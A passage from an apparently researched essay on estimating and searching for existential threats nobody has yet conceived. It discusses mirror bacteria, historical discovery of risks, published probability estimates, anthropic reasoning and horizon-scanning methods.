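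In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and put it within reach of more people. The summary of the board's brief, *Mirror Life*, calls for international guardrails well before anyone can create it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland in February that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not already imposed a moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life.

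There seems to be little immediate danger. Ireland (2026) reports in a second article, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, that no research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by RAND in November, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that scientists might be able to build one in ten to 30 years.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science, and that rules based on speculation could obstruct useful medical research. That is a reason to be careful about what the rules cover, but it doesn't show that a mirror bacterium would be safe. Andy Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, disputes the danger itself, arguing in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists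 Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and probably wouldn't survive well. Others note that some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognizes both. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, grants in Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) that such bacteria might evade biological recognition, but says nobody knows whether they would be viable outside very controlled conditions.

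At a September 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Researchers should be able to get some of it. Fady thinks they could check how the immune system responds to mirror components without bringing anyone closer to creating a mirror organism. His simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. Esvelt says that no one has yet seriously tried to refute the hypothesis.

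Coefficient Giving helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that asked the National Academies to hold that workshop. A sceptic could say that a foundation looking for catastrophic threats will find some whether or not they are real. The best protection against this is to have people with no stake in the answer run the experiments.

### How the threats were found

The table counts the ozone hole separately from ozone depletion, because different people found it in a different way.

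| Threat | Described | Already possible by then? | What people were doing when they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 1896 | Yes, for about a century | Explaining the ice ages |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Yes, for 44 years | Asking what became of a gas in the air |
| Asteroid impact as a cause of extinction | 1980 | Yes, always | Working out how long a layer of clay took to form |
| Nuclear winter | 1982–83 | Yes, for about 25 years | Studying ozone after a nuclear war |
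| Antarctic ozone hole | 1985 | Yes, for several years | Taking routine measurements |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | 1942 | No, and it never was | Designing the bomb |
| Loss of control to machines | 1951 | No | Thinking about the future of computers |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | 1986 | No | Designing molecular machines |
| Strangelets from a collider | 1999 | No, and probably never | Answering a reader's letter |
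| Mirror bacteria | 1992, and fully in 2024 | No | Commenting on a new protein, then searching for biological risks |

In all five cases where the danger already existed, the people who found it were working on something else. Crutzen and Birks came closest to a deliberate search, since they were studying the harm a nuclear war would do, but they found a different harm from the one they expected. An existing danger often leaves traces that someone can find by accident, such as too much iridium or too little ozone. The people who described dangers from future technology early, when there were no traces to find, were mostly building the technology or knew it well.

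Mirror bacteria are the only threat on the list identified through a deliberate search for catastrophic risks. The chemists at Purdue had already published the central idea in 1992, but it was neglected until Open Philanthropy and Esvelt took it seriously and brought together experts who didn't normally talk to each other. Such a search could find other neglected warnings, but its success is only weak evidence that anyone can find a threat no one has thought of.

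Whether a threat counts as new also depends on how finely people divide the list. Stefan Schubert, who led the study of how people judge extinction, writes in a comment on MichaelDickens's post that few risks may be truly unknown, because broad categories such as AI already cover so much. Mirror bacteria, for example, could be called a version of Drexler's artificial "bacteria", and a panel in 1930 that listed "terrible new weapons" would in a sense have covered nuclear war. But a broad heading gives little practical help. Even the people who worried about nuclear war in 1960, who knew exactly which weapons they feared, had no reason to store food in case harvests failed for years.

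These cases include only threats that somebody noticed, which biases the tally. Suppose that twenty threats are possible, and that only ten of them leave traces in ordinary scientific measurements. Scientists find eight of those ten and one of the others. A historian would count nine discoveries, eight of them made through ordinary measurements, and might conclude that measurement reveals most threats. But nine of the eleven threats still unknown would be of the kind that measurements miss.

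The delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason. If a threat became possible in 1950 and nobody has described it yet, it has gone unnoticed for 76 years, longer than ozone depletion or nuclear winter did, but nobody can add it to the table. Torres thinks there may be dangers that human minds could never grasp, as a dog in Hiroshima could not have understood the bomb. The table also could not include a threat that killed everyone before anyone noticed it, because no one would be left to record it.

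These biases make it hard to use the table to estimate the probability that more threats exist. The list of false alarms is probably also incomplete, because scientists who think of a way the world could be destroyed but quickly find a flaw in the idea rarely publish it.

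## Can a probability be put on a threat nobody has conceived?

By 2020, Michael Aird, who keeps a database of existential risk estimates, had found only two published estimates of the risk from threats nobody has conceived. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance that "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), written mainly by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, gives 0.1 percent for "unknown consequences" over the same period. Ord's figure is about 33 times as high.

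### Where the two numbers come from

Neither number comes from a calculation. Ord explains his in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He set it no lower because people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict today's greatest threats, as in his example of 1930. He admits he has a weaker defence against someone who thinks the number should be higher. The estimate covers only one century, and he thinks humanity has a decent chance of starting to manage such risks better within that time.

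Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put this one anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird doubts anyone can be even that precise, and suspects the order of magnitude is uncertain. He is also surprised by how high the figure is compared with Ord's others. It equals Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, is about 33 times the figure for nuclear war, and makes up a fifth of Ord's total risk of 1 in 6.

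Pamlin and Armstrong estimate a 5 percent chance that an unknown risk will make society and ecosystems dangerously unstable, and a 0.1 percent chance that it will go on to have an "infinite" impact, in effect the end of civilization. They describe these figures as experts' best guesses. Pamlin told Vice that unknown consequences are "almost the most difficult but also the most interesting category" for people who work on risk.

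The category differs slightly from Ord's because it includes dangers that people have described but consider far-fetched, such as a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, a computer game so addictive that players die rather than stop, and hostile aliens who pick up our signals. Pamlin and Armstrong argue that many of today's risks would once have sounded ridiculous, so absurdity is a poor guide. That is a reason to check strange ideas, but as the EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk* observes, most ideas people laugh at now will probably stay laughable. Ord puts aliens and radical experiments in a separate category of "other" risks, with a probability of 1 in 50. Adding that to his 1 in 30 widens the gap between the two estimates to a factor of 53.

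Much of the gap, though, comes from a broader disagreement about how dangerous the century is. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, which is 20 times Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 1 in 20,000. His estimate for unknown threats is 33 times his estimate for nuclear war, and theirs is 20 times, so they roughly agree on how the unknown compares with a familiar danger.

Leslie and Bostrom allow for unknown threats but don't assign them a probability. Pablo Stafforini, commenting on MichaelDickens's post, points out that some estimates imply one. The doomsday argument, for instance, gives a total risk of extinction without considering any particular danger, so subtracting the risk from known dangers leaves the risk from unknown ones. If the total is 20 percent and the known dangers account for 15, that leaves 5. But if the known dangers could account for anywhere from 5 to 20 percent,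 the remainder could be anywhere from zero to 15 percent, and the doomsday argument is also disputed.

Forecasters normally test their probabilities against what happens, but that isn't possible here. Betting odds don't help either, since, as Bostrom remarks, only a fool would bet on human extinction. A bet on an unconceived threat would be even harder to arrange, because nobody could specify the threat.

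### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

We can put an upper limit on the risk from natural threats without knowing what they are. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates one for all natural causes together.

Suppose that natural causes have a constant chance μ of wiping out humanity in any year. The chance that humanity survives for t years is then

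e^(−μt).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate μ gave humanity a 10 percent chance of surviving that long, then e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, and μ is 2.3 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would have been one in a million.

A longer record lowers the limit. A fossil from Morocco may put the origin of modern humans 315,000 years ago, our ancestors split from those of the Neanderthals perhaps 588,000 years ago, and the genus *Homo* is about two million years old. The table converts the results to risks per century.

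| Length of the record | Risk per century that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Risk per century that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| 315,000 years | 0.073% | 0.44% |
| 588,000 years | 0.039% | 0.23% |
| 2 million years | 0.012% | 0.069% |

If a given rate leaves a 10 percent chance of surviving, it doesn't follow that the rate has a 10 percent chance of being right. Someone who began with a strong reason to believe in a higher rate could still believe in it after seeing a record that would be unlikely at that rate. But the figures in the last column would outweigh almost any initial reason.

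The limit on natural extinction risk covers threats nobody has conceived, because they would have killed our ancestors whether or not anyone understood them. If there are fifty unknown ways for nature to destroy us, their combined probability must be below that limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check the result against other species. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for a typical species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Nobody has identified some of their causes, so these checks also cover unknown dangers. By a recent estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about once every 17,000 years, but this frequency doesn't contradict the result. Humanity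 would have lived through roughly a dozen of them, so they can't usually be fatal to the species.

This calculation doesn't apply to new technology, because it requires a risk that has stayed the same or fallen, and our ancestors faced no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. If we count only the 81 years since 1945, the rate that leaves a 10 percent chance of survival is 2.3 divided by 81, or 2.8 percent a year, which adds up to a 94 percent chance of extinction per century. Our survival since 1945 is therefore meaningful evidence only against risks far greater than those Ord or Pamlin and Armstrong estimate.

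Technology can also make natural threats worse. Travel can spread a new disease, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The limit is still of some use for these threats. Someone who thinks natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 under the most cautious limit, or 870 under the strictest. The limit is much less useful for estimating the risk of permanent collapse, because civilization did not exist for most of those 200,000 years.

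### Would survivors see a misleading record?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that leave no observers. The earlier example of 1,000 planets shows this bias. Disasters sterilized 100 planets under a mild theory and 990 under a harsh one, but all the survivors had the same unbroken record.

That example left out how long the record was. If natural disasters were very frequent, most species that produced scientists would have done so unusually fast, before a disaster struck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues imagine a species with a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year and a one in a million chance of taking the step that leads to science. Hardly any such species succeeds, and those that do have existed for only about 1,000 years on average at that point. Our record is 200 times as long. In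 this model, the bias can raise the one in a million limit by a factor of only 1.2, and the 10 percent limit by a factor of less than two, however rarely species take the step.

The bias can be much greater if science can't appear quickly. If a species always needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, so its survival would be no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. (They give 1 in 200 million, apparently a slip.) Anyone who accepts that we survived against such odds has to explain why developing science early would be even less likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also cite archaeological evidence that development can happen at very different speeds. Artwork and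 advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used a similar argument about a disaster that would destroy everything. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if some of it dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at the speed of light. We could never have observed this and survived. If it were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the change reached them. But Earth formed billions of years after many other habitable planets probably did. They concluded that such an event happens less than once in a billion years. The same reasoning covers any other disaster that would sterilize our whole region of space, including those physicists have not thought of.

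More recently, Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* argues against the claim that unobservable disasters bias the record. The disagreement depends partly on what we count as our evidence. If our evidence is that this particular planet has survived, the chance of that was 90 percent under the mild theory and 1 percent under the harsh theory, so our survival favours the mild theory by 90 to 1. If our evidence is only that someone, somewhere, looks back on an unbroken record, that was nearly certain under both theories, so it favours neither.

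The self-indication assumption gives the same 90 to 1, because there are 900 inhabited planets under the mild theory and 10 under the harsh one. But anyone who relies on it for reassurance about asteroids should also accept its more worrying implication, discussed earlier, that the Great Filter is probably ahead of us. Ord concedes in the interview that some theories of observation selection would create problems for parts of his book. Observation selection affects the evidence from other mammals less, since we would be here whether or not a particular species of antelope had died out.

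### Do newer threats look worse?

There is no long record to use for technology, so MichaelDickens looks for a trend in Ord's list. Ord gives asteroids about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance this century and supervolcanoes 1 in 10,000. Nuclear war and climate change, which became possible or serious in the twentieth century, get 1 in 1,000 each. Engineered pandemics get 1 in 30, and AI, still a mostly future danger in 2020, gets 1 in 10. If newer threats tend to be worse, those not yet discovered may be worse still. MichaelDickens is at most 50 percent confident that this is correct, and he lists four objections.

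One objection is that AI is a special case. Humans control the future because they are the most intelligent species, and something more intelligent could take that control away. It's hard to see how another technology could do the same, and a friendly superintelligence might protect people from everything else. MichaelDickens finds only this objection compelling, though he isn't confident in it. He allows that even a superintelligence might fail to foresee some dangers.

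Newer threats may also look worse than they are. Suppose that ten new threats each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000, but that researchers know so little about them that half their estimates are ten times too high and half are ten times too low. The estimates then average about 1 in 200, five times the true risk. As researchers learned more, their estimates would move towards 1 in 1,000, and older threats would look safer simply because people had studied them for longer. MichaelDickens replies that the danger from modern technology is well supported in some cases, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Aird thinks that surviving several more dangerous technologies would be a good reason to worry less about the next one, but that nobody has this evidence yet.

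People may also get better at managing risk before the unknown threats arrive. This was one of Ord's reasons for not putting the probability above 1 in 30. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concludes that such a lasting fall in risk is unlikely. If he is right, Ord loses one of his few reasons for not setting the figure higher. MichaelDickens says the improvement may happen only if people take unknown threats seriously now.

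His remaining objection is that there may be no important threats left to find. He tried to test this by classifying every possible way for humanity to end, but gave up after about a dozen categories, including molecules that jam cell machinery and people everywhere losing the desire to have children. The categories were too vague to show where the danger would come from, and he thought a list detailed enough to be useful would be impossibly long.

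Stefan Schubert's comment that broad headings such as AI may already cover most threats affects how Ord's estimates should be combined. Ord's interviewers raise the same point, asking what is left when the list already has computers, the life sciences and nuclear physics. One of them suggests "killer philosophy". If Ord's 1 in 10 for AI includes ways for AI to go wrong that nobody has imagined, his 1 in 30 for unforeseen threats should exclude them to avoid counting them twice. Mirror bacteria show how hard it is to keep the headings apart. Nobody had worked out that danger properly in 2020, and a reader of Ord's list could have put it under either engineered pandemics or unforeseen threats.

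Lists that treat each threat separately also miss combinations of known threats. Torres gives the example of a war between India and Pakistan that kills two billion people and pushes weakened ecosystems into a collapse that kills four billion more. Pamlin and Armstrong's eleven named risks make 55 possible pairs, and few researchers have studied any of them.

An experiment suggests that people leave too little room for whatever is missing from a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, and asked how often each was to blame. Some saw a version with several major causes removed. They should have attributed far more failures to "all other problems" than people who saw the full diagram did, but they attributed only slightly more. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Ord at least listed unknown threats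 separately, but the experiment is a reason to distrust any list whose author considered each named threat at length and the rest only briefly.

It is also possible to worry too much about unconceived threats. In the interview, Ord says that uncertainty generally makes a danger worse. If we knew a nuclear winter would leave survivors, for example, we could stop worrying that it would cause extinction. Arden Koehler objects that people are most uncertain about the things they haven't thought of, so this reasoning could make them worry without limit. Ord agrees that worrying about a danger requires some positive argument for it. He would be much less concerned about AI without the argument that intelligence gave humans their power. Nobody can make an argument like that for a particular unconceived threat, so the case has to come from the general record of discovery, which justifies some concern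 but doesn't establish how much.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

When experts say that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, the larger danger is often that the experts are mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this precise in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the experts' argument is sound. The total probability is

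P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety study finds a 1 in a billion chance that an experiment will destroy the world. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study contains a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error then contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the total risk, while the possibility that the study is sound contributes only about 1 in a billion. The total is about a hundred times what the study reported.

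Most experiments with a faulty safety study would still harm nobody, because an error in the study doesn't make the experiment dangerous. If the chance of disaster after an error were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the total would be only 1.1 in a billion, and the study's estimate would have been nearly right. So the total depends heavily on this chance, P(X | not A), which the study itself doesn't help to estimate. It is easier to estimate how often such studies are wrong. Ord and his co-authors used the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide, and physicists' wrong prediction for the bomb test at Bikini Atoll is another kind of evidence.

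A safety argument can fail because of a threat nobody has conceived. Experts who assess a new technology normally list the ways it could cause harm and show that each is unlikely. If the list is incomplete, the conclusion may be wrong even when every step is correct. The formula doesn't identify what is missing, but it rules out reporting a risk of one in a billion when the list has a 1 in 100 chance of omitting something important.

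It also favours safety arguments that don't depend on a list, such as the one from cosmic rays hitting the Moon. A second, independent argument also adds a great deal of protection. In the example, if two unrelated arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only one time in a million, and the total risk would fall back to about 1.1 in a billion. Pamlin and Armstrong likewise put more trust in a conclusion when many independent models and theories support it. They add that a fringe theory can matter even if it's probably false. If a theory has a 1 percent chance of being right and predicts a 10 percent chance of disaster, it contributes a risk of 1 in 1,000.

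### "Something else" as a hypothesis

The formula needs a probability for the case in which the experts are wrong, and philosophers of science have long known a general version of this problem. We use Bayes' theorem to revise the probabilities of several hypotheses when new evidence arrives. We multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by how strongly it predicted the evidence, then scale the results so that they add up to one. The hypotheses have to cover every possibility, so a complete list needs a catch-all, "something else", but nobody can work out how strongly that catch-all predicts any piece of evidence.

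Suppose a scientist in the early 1980s sees very low ozone readings over Antarctica year after year. She starts with a 90 percent probability that the instrument is faulty, 9 percent that the weather is odd, and 1 percent that the cause is something else. A fault or odd weather would each produce readings like these only once in 1,000 cases. If "something else" would produce them half the time, its probability rises from 1 percent to 83 percent. If it would produce them once in 1,000 cases, its probability stays at 1 percent. Bayes' theorem can't tell her which of these rates to use, because "something else" stands for every theory that nobody has proposed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 that to know how likely the evidence is under such a catch-all, we would have to predict the future course of science. He recommended leaving the catch-all out and comparing the named theories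 with each other. That can be enough for choosing between two named theories, but it doesn't give the probability of the catch-all itself.

Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the catch-all has usually contained the truth. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when a better one that fitted the same evidence had not occurred to anyone. Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking good theories too. Critics reply that there are now far more scientists than in Darwin's day, so they should miss less. Stanford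 thinks modern grants and peer review may make scientists less willing to explore radical ideas.

His argument resembles Ord's about the experts of 1930, but his concerns explanations of evidence that scientists already have. It might apply to a threat that is possible now, since such a threat may have left unexplained traces, as ozone loss did, but not to a threat from the technology of 2090, which has left no traces to explain.

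Stanford's argument also supports only part of a risk estimate. For a catastrophe to happen, a sufficiently deadly unconceived threat must exist or become possible, and it must then strike before anyone stops it. Someone who gives the first condition a probability of 1 in 3 and the second 1 in 10 gets Ord's 1 in 30, while 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 give Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 percent. A record of missed ideas is evidence for the first condition but very little evidence for the second.

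Torres goes further, arguing that because some dangers may be beyond human understanding, we should raise our estimate of the risk of annihilation, whatever it is now. That can't be right as a general rule, because someone who had just raised their estimate for this reason would have to raise it again. Limited understanding also hides reasons for safety. The scientists who in 1942 feared igniting the atmosphere would have worried less if they had known more physics. The argument works better against people who have given unknown dangers no probability at all.

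### Counting species nobody has seen

Biologists can estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet seen. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collector catches 1,000 butterflies, and 30 species turn up exactly once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent. This is because any of the 1,000 was equally likely to be caught last, and the last one would have been a new species only if no other butterfly in the collection matched it, which is true of 30 of them.

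This method doesn't work for existential threats, because we don't find them by repeated sampling, as we do animals caught in a net. Each of the ten threats in the previous section's table appears once, so the method gives a 100 percent chance that the next threat on the list will be new, but only because the table has one line for the discovery of each threat. Even a sensible answer would be the chance that the next threat described is new, and we want the chance that an undescribed one kills us.

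Counting catastrophes instead of descriptions gives no estimate, because the number of human extinctions is zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The method also assumes that the collector keeps sampling from the same population, but each new technology may add threats.

The method could work for smaller disasters that happen often. If investigators had studied 200 serious accidents at chemical plants, and 14 had causes that appeared only once, the chance that the next accident would have a new cause would be about 7 percent. An industry could use such figures to estimate how complete its list of dangers was, but not to determine whether the rare accident that could end civilization is one that nobody has listed.

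### What happens to the estimate when someone finds a new threat?

Suppose Ord had set aside 1 in 30 for unforeseen threats in 2020 and then read about mirror bacteria in 2024. It seems natural to subtract the newly discovered risk from the 1 in 30 and leave his other estimates unchanged. Some economists defend a similar rule, that learning of a new possibility should not change how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

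The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this rule is sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. This new possibility makes you think an affair is less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, because the party would explain why two friends were meeting in secret.

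Discovering a threat can also raise the estimated risk from the threats still undiscovered. Suppose there is either one unconceived threat or ten, with even odds, and each carries a 0.3 percent risk this century. The expected risk is 5.5 times 0.3 percent, or 1.65 percent. Researchers then run a search that has a 10 percent chance of finding each threat, and they find exactly one. That result had a 10 percent chance if there was only one threat and a 39 percent chance if there were ten, so the probability that there were ten rises from 50 to about 79 percent. On average, about seven threats now remain undiscovered, with a total risk of 2.1 percent, nearly a third higher than before the search. If the researchers had found nothing, the estimate would have fallen to about 1.05 percent.

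The discovery that mirror bacteria could be a threat should probably have raised Ord's estimate if it came as a surprise, and lowered it if he had expected several such discoveries by then. Nobody knows which applies, because nobody had written down how many new threats to expect.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson also point out that people seem to learn when they are likely to be missing something. An engineer expects more surprises from the first flight of a new rocket than from the ten-thousandth flight of an airliner, and is usually right. Similarly, we can have good reason to expect more unconceived threats from synthetic biology than from bridge-building, even if we have no good way to choose between probabilities of 1 in 30 and 1 in 300.

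## How can anyone search for threats not yet conceived?

If people can tell where they are likely to be missing something, they can at least look there. Some researchers ask specialists in many fields what has begun to worry them. Others list the systems human life depends on and ask what could break each one. Still others write detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened. Several of these methods come from fields with more everyday concerns, such as conservation and insurance, where it is easier to see whether they work.

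### Asking a panel

Horizon scanning is a structured search, usually by a panel of experts, for early signs of new threats and opportunities. Conservation scientists have run a worldwide scan every year since 2009, and Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) describe how it works in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*. Over several months, about 25 people search papers, reports and conference talks, and each submits short summaries of two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important. Everyone scores the full list without knowing who suggested what. A facilitator keeps the 30 or so issues with the highest scores and gives each member about five to investigate, usually outside the member's own specialty, in the hope that they will have fewer preconceptions. The panel then meets to discuss each shortlisted issue, and members score the shortlist again in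 private. The top 15 issues are published in a scientific journal.

This procedure adapts the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions at least twice, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, in the hope that they will converge on a better answer. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) often uses variations on a newer method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which doesn't aim for agreement. Experts argue about their differences directly in a workshop, then each gives a final estimate anonymously, and the facilitator combines the estimates.

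The discussion matters because averages favour familiar issues. Suppose 25 panellists score issues from 0 to 100, and all give a well-known problem 50. One gives an obscure threat 95 because she understands the chemistry, but the other 24 give it 20, so its average is only 23. If she persuades half of the others to raise their scores to 80, the average rises to 52 and the obscure threat moves ahead. In the conservation scan, however, the first cut comes before the meeting, so the threat might be dropped before she can argue for it. A facilitator could prevent this by keeping any issue on which the scores are sharply divided. Wintle and colleagues point out that an average can hide such a split, and suggest measuring how far the panellists agree.

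They also find that panellists drift towards well-known issues even when asked to find new ones. One remedy is to ask all panellists whether they have heard of each issue and drop those that most of them know. CSER suggests secretly asking some panellists to criticize any emerging consensus.

Software can search far more material than a panel can, but most of these tools rely on keywords, so users need some idea of what to look for. A biosecurity system used by the Australian government partly avoids this problem by searching for words such as "disease", "outbreak" and "dead", which describe harm without specifying its cause. It once picked up a report of oyster herpes at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Analysts then learned that businesses ruined by the virus were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture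 equipment on arrival. Although biologists already knew about the virus, the authorities had not known that it could spread this way. The same approach could reveal an unknown disease, but only after it had started to kill something.

### What the panels have found

Conservation scientists later reviewed the 15 issues from their 2009 scan. Five had clearly grown in importance, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. The scan identified microplastics well before many of the people who needed to know had heard of them. In a 2010 survey of 12 conservation organizations, more than three-quarters of respondents were unaware of microplastics, although scientists had been publishing on them for several years. Wintle and colleagues say that researchers still need to study issues that a scan missed and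 that later became important.

In 2024 Dal Prá and co-authors ran a similar scan for global catastrophic risks. Jehn, one of the 32 scientists on the panel, describes the results in *What could go wrong?* (2025). The panel members submitted 96 issues they thought were getting too little attention, then cut them to 15. Some of the 15 are quite specific, such as the risk that collisions between satellites set off a chain reaction of debris that makes low orbit unusable, or that the loss of a few trading hubs stops supplies around the world. Others are broad, such as governments' declining ability to provide services, or the use of AI to produce falsehoods.

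At least eight of the 15 concern AI or climate change, both well-known subjects, and an American scientist, Donald Kessler, described the chain reaction of satellite collisions in 1978. The panel was looking for neglected issues and found them. Its selection method also made an unfamiliar threat less likely to survive. By Jehn's account, the panel kept the issues that most members considered most important. Wintle and colleagues advise against ranking by importance at this stage and prefer less subjective criteria, such as how likely an issue is to pass some threshold by a given date. A strange idea that only one member understood would probably have been dropped along with the other 81.

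The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to start with possible futures instead of a list of issues. For *Risks on the horizon* (2024), staff combined early signs of change from their regular scans into snapshots of worlds that might result, then asked what could go wrong in each. They identified 40 risks in ten groups. In a Delphi survey on the risks' severity and scope, experts judged three to be potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters, and a loss of power by humans. According to the Commission's *Risks on the Horizon Project* page, such methods "do not rely on a risk already being known". That may be true of the method, but all three results are broad headings for long-standing worries, including humans' loss of power, which Turing talked about in 1951.

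The Joint Research Centre also warns that many of the 40 risks would be manageable alone but very dangerous together. Forty risks form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, far too many for a panel to discuss.

Even the most extensive list of possible crises includes only threats that were already in a document or that an expert had already thought of. Tähtinen and two co-authors compiled it from 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts. It contains 153 possible crises, ranging from uncontrolled AI to a lack of broadband. Anyone who wants to check whether a danger is already known could start there.

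### Working backward from what people depend on

A search can also start from the harm. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing every global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a way for the failure to spread worldwide, and a reason why nobody prevented it. The paper sorts critical systems into seven groups, from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to ecosystems and technology. A failure can spread naturally through air or water, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm. Prevention can fail at four levels, from one person's mistake to a lack of cooperation between countries. That makes 84 combinations, not counting cases where two systems fail together.

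For example, a researcher studying threats to food would ask what could block sunlight everywhere at once, because almost all food comes from plants, which need sunlight. Enough fine material lifted above the rain could block sunlight this widely, because winds would carry the material around the world. Avin and colleagues list three known ways this could happen: an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war. The researcher would then ask why such a disaster might not be prevented. People may lack the technology to deflect an asteroid, or may fail to settle the political conflict behind a war. Finally, the researcher would look for other ways that much material could reach the upper atmosphere.

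Someone who had done this in 1960 might have come close to discovering nuclear winter. Scientists knew that large volcanic eruptions could cool the climate, so it would have been natural to ask whether a nuclear war could do the same. Someone who asked could still have got the answer wrong, as the National Academy of Sciences committee did in 1975.

Avin and colleagues hope that exploring the less familiar combinations will reveal some "unknown unknowns", though they admit that even a complete search would guarantee nothing. But a new threat may belong to a combination that already looks well covered. For example, mirror bacteria would attack living bodies and spread by copying themselves, as ordinary pathogens do, so a researcher who concentrated on the gaps would have missed them.

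The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction started with known hazards and asked which could grow into a catastrophe. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on 302 hazards from an existing catalogue and narrowed them to ten. According to Jehn, these are volcanic aerosols, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, hazards from internet-connected devices, international armed conflict, and the environmental damage it causes. Stauffer and colleagues treated climate change and AI separately, as forces that could affect many hazards at once.

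Stauffer and colleagues also described traits that the worst hazards share, which could help identify new hazards that no amount of shortening an existing list would reveal. The worst hazards tend to grow exponentially, cross borders, damage several systems at once, cause irreversible changes, and get past the usual emergency response. A funder could check a proposed technology for these traits before anyone builds it. Mirror bacteria would have most of them, but CFCs would have seemed to have hardly any in 1930. Because the traits come from known dangers, the check works best for new threats that resemble old ones.

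### Writing disasters in advance

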